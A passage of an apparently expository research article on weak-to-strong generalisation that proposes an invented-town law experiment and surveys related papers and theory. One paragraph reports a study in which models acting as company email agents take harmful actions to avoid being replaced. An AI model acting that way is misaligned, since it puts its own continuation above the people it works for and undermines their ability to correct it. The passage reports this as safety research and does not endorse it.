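| Correct and misleading hints together, with instructions on which to follow | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Same examples with no hint, the correct hint and the misleading hint | 60.0 | 84.2 |
| As above, but with a penalty for giving the answer after the misleading hint | 96.3 | 100.0 |

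Adding the correct hint alone left the model close to an even split. It could probably ignore the hint because either rule already produced the right answer. The last method minimises:

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

L₀, L₊ and L₋ measure the model's error with no hint, the correct hint and the misleading hint, while λ and γ set the strength of the extra terms. Subtracting L₋ rewards the model for not producing the answer after the misleading hint, so its output starts to depend on the hint. All the labels in this experiment were correct, so it does not show whether the method would overcome a supervisor's mistakes. It suggests that experimenters who add a written statement of intent to weak labels should check whether the student uses it.

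A student's preference between two rules means little if it could have learned only one of them. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) therefore includes control experiments with unambiguous data in its test of whether the language model RoBERTa prefers grammatical or superficial patterns. For the statute, the experimenter can fine-tune a separate copy of the student on each town's correct rulings. If the student learns the harbour-first rule easily but the night-first rule with difficulty, its choice may reflect how hard the rules are to learn more than whether it follows intent.

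The choice can also depend on when pretraining stopped. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a model arithmetic problems whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by one whose answer was 8. A model that continues the pattern will say 4. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its results on standard benchmarks stayed stable. Fine-tuning experiments showed similar swings. Results from one student are therefore weak evidence about a training method, and the experimenter should repeat the test with several checkpoints or models.

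### Teaching the law before supervising

The experimenter can avoid the tie by first giving the student the relevant knowledge. In stage one, the student trains on documents about the town, such as newspaper articles and council minutes, with no labelled cases. The documents explain that the night rule prevails because the harbour office closes at sunset, but never report the outcome of a conflict case. In stage two, the student trains on the weak supervisor's labels.

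If the student knew only one law, it could answer from the documents and ignore the supervisor's labels. Stage one should therefore also cover a neighbouring town where all lost objects go to the mayor, and the stage-two cases should not name the town. The labels on simpler cases then show which town's law the supervisor means, and the student has to supply the priority rule from its own knowledge.

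Changing what stage one teaches about the first town gives different predictions for the conflict cases:

| What the student learns about the first town | If it copies the labels | If it uses the labels to identify the law |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Harbour master | Harbour master |
| The rules, but not which one prevails | Harbour master | Harbour master |
| All the rules, with night prevailing | Harbour master | Nearest resident |
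| All the rules, but the finder keeps the object when both exceptions apply | Harbour master | Finder |

The last row is a control for a student that happens to favour the night rule for some other reason. If its answers change from the nearest resident to the finder when only the documents change, they evidently depend on what the student learned in stage one. The second row is a baseline. If the student gets 50% of conflict cases right in the third condition but names the nearest resident in only 5% of them in the second, about 45 percentage points depend on knowing the priority rule.

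Before stage two, the experimenter should ask a copy of the student directly which rule prevails. If the student never learned the answer, the experiment can't show whether weak supervision elicits it. The experimenter should ask again after stage two to distinguish a student that has forgotten the rule from one that can still state it but imitates the supervisor.

Burns and colleagues tried a version of the two-stage design on real chat data in their original weak-to-strong study. They first trained the student to predict the chatbot replies, good and bad, without showing it which ones people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. But some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the student could have learned something about good answers from them. The town's documents avoid this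 problem because the experimenter writes them and knows what they contain.

A more recent experiment shows that a first stage of training can strongly affect what a model learns from the second. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese. One copy's documents explained it by a preference for affordable things, and the other's by a preference for American things. Both copies then trained on identical chats that expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the affordability copy favoured cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the other copy took more pro-American positions on political questions.

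Li and colleagues also tested the method on models acting as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and have a chance to do harm to prevent it. Teaching the principles first and then training on examples of good behaviour cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on examples with written reasoning, without first teaching the principles, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

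Neither experiment tested whether prior teaching can outweigh a supervisor's mistakes, because the examples in both were ambiguous or incomplete but not wrong. The effects may also be fragile. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after reasoning training. On realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI.

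### Which mistakes the student copies

The student in the worked experiment may beat its supervisor or copy it, depending on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial labels. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student improved little on the supervisor. When they instead trained the student on correct labels with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels.

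They also compared several patterns of error on ordinary language tasks, again at equal accuracy. In one, the wrong labels fell on the longest questions, and the student quickly learned to copy this pattern. In an extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the added reward for confidence.

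An experimenter can run the same comparison with the town's law and control all of the content. One supervisor could make all its mistakes in conflict cases, another could make them at random, and a third could make them whenever the finder's name begins with certain letters. If all three are 70% accurate, any difference between their students must come from the pattern of errors and how it interacts with what the students have already learned.

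*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concludes from earlier theory that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one for a given student, because a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) separates error caused by random noise from error caused by misleading patterns in the data, and finds that the similarity between the supervisor's and student's features affects how much error the student inherits.

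Other synthetic experiments remove language altogether. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) starts with an ideal representation of the data and adds noise to its parameters, a little for the strong model (a setting of 0.1) and a lot for the weak model (9). The weak model trains on correct data and then labels new data for the strong one. This gives precise control over how much better the strong model's representation is. But that advantage is built in, so the experiment cannot show how a language model would come to have such a representation or recognise what the supervisor meant.

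### What the theory of pretraining adds

Two theoretical papers from May 2026 are about what a student must already have before weak labels can help it. Yao and colleagues analyse a model in which the correct label depends only on how far an input points along a direction *v\** in a high-dimensional space. The supervisor uses a somewhat wrong direction. Pretraining finds the direction in which the unlabelled data vary most, and Yao and colleagues assume that this is already fairly close to *v\**.

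Yao and colleagues show that for certain difficult tasks, a student with a random starting direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. A student that starts close enough to the truth stays close while it trains on weak labels. Leaving out a term that vanishes in high dimensions, its expected squared distance from the truth after *T* steps is at most:

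c^T · D₀ + (1 − c^T) · D∞, where D∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here *c* is slightly below 1, so the bound moves gradually from D₀, which depends on the starting point, to D∞. The first part of D∞ comes from random noise (*G*) and shrinks with the step size δ. The second comes from the supervisor's systematic bias φ, and smaller steps do not reduce it. The symbol μ measures how sharply the error rises with distance from the truth.

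The bound does not guarantee that the student beats its supervisor. If the supervisor is close to the truth, its squared distance from the truth is at most φ²/μ², half of the bias term in the student's limit. The student can also copy this supervisor exactly, and in simulations, very long training brought the student back towards the supervisor's level. Students that started far from the truth never beat the supervisor.

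Yao and colleagues also trained students from 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, using models with about 1 billion parameters as supervisors. The task was to judge which chatbot replies were more helpful or harmless. Students from the earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia's, did not outperform their supervisors. Performance rose with later checkpoints and then levelled off. This fits the theory, but an early checkpoint is worse at nearly everything, so the result does not show that knowledge of these particular concepts made the difference. The two-stage design could test that by adding one piece of knowledge at a time.

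Awano and Suzuki start with a student whose pretraining has narrowed the target down to a small set of dimensions, and the student has to find the exact direction within it. They prove that the number of examples it needs grows roughly as *s*^(3/2), where *s* is the number of dimensions in this smaller space, and not with the size of the whole space. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions, of which 128 were relevant, suitable parts of the student reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target (where 1 is perfect) within 10,000 steps. The parts responsible for a second task kept their alignment of about 1.0 with that task.

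After 20 million steps, the student fine-tuned on correct labels had still not fully learned the target, and training had already pulled its parts for the second task towards that target. The comparison favours weak supervision, though, because the weakly supervised student trained mostly on inputs from the relevant dimensions, while the student with correct labels trained on inputs from the whole space.

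In Awano and Suzuki's proof, the student surpasses its supervisor by learning the task without losing its other abilities, but the supervisor's errors still limit the student's accuracy on the task. The theory therefore helps explain how weak labels could draw out latent knowledge, but not how a student would correct a supervisor that gets every conflict case wrong. It also assumes the supervisor is already nearly right, and covers only certain symmetrical reward functions.

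Other theories need no pretraining. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three advantages these theories give the student: greater capacity, different regularisation (limits on how closely it fits the labels) and early stopping. It then studies a student and supervisor that choose from the same set of functions, with the student trained until it stops improving. Such mechanisms can help a student avoid reproducing some of its supervisor's errors, but they give it no way to determine which of two towns it is in when the labels are identical. The two-stage experiment would therefore still need stage one.

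### Whether the results would apply to real models

The main reason to use an invented system is to avoid pretraining leakage. In the town experiment, the model is given descriptions of the priority rule but no examples of anyone applying it, and the experimenter knows exactly what the model has been given.

The opposing view is that an invented system removes the concepts, such as honesty or safe code, that Burns and colleagues hope imperfect labels can draw out. A student model that fails to infer an arbitrary rule about harbours might still understand that a user wants code that works.

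Familiar concepts give models useful preferences. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), two versions of GPT-3 saw reviews whose labels fitted both the sentiment and something trivial, such as sentence length or the presence of the word "food". Both generally relied on sentiment. On pairs of sentences, however, the original version tended to rely on shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions relied on meaning. An earlier finding cited in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) helps explain such preferences. A feature's influence depends on how easy it is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. Pretraining doesn't make an arbitrary rule about harbours comparably easy to extract, so a test based on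 one could underestimate real models.

The town experiment could also give too optimistic a result, because the student knows nothing about its supervisor. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, including mistaken ones, because they will have read so much human writing. The experimenter can give the student similar knowledge in stage one, with documents about a clerk who always sends harbour finds to the harbour master, even at night. The student would then know both the law and the clerk's habit, and the labels would match the habit perfectly. If it still followed the law and named the nearest resident, it would be doing something closer to what people hope for from real models. But it would need some indication that the experimenter wants it to apply the law, because otherwise it could reasonably take its task to be predicting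 the clerk's rulings.

The two-stage design partly addresses the objection by giving the student concepts to draw on, but a few million words about one town can't provide knowledge as deep as what a model knows about honesty or helpfulness. The experiment is therefore better for comparing training methods than for predicting how well they will work in a real product. Even tests with real data can be poor predictors. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.
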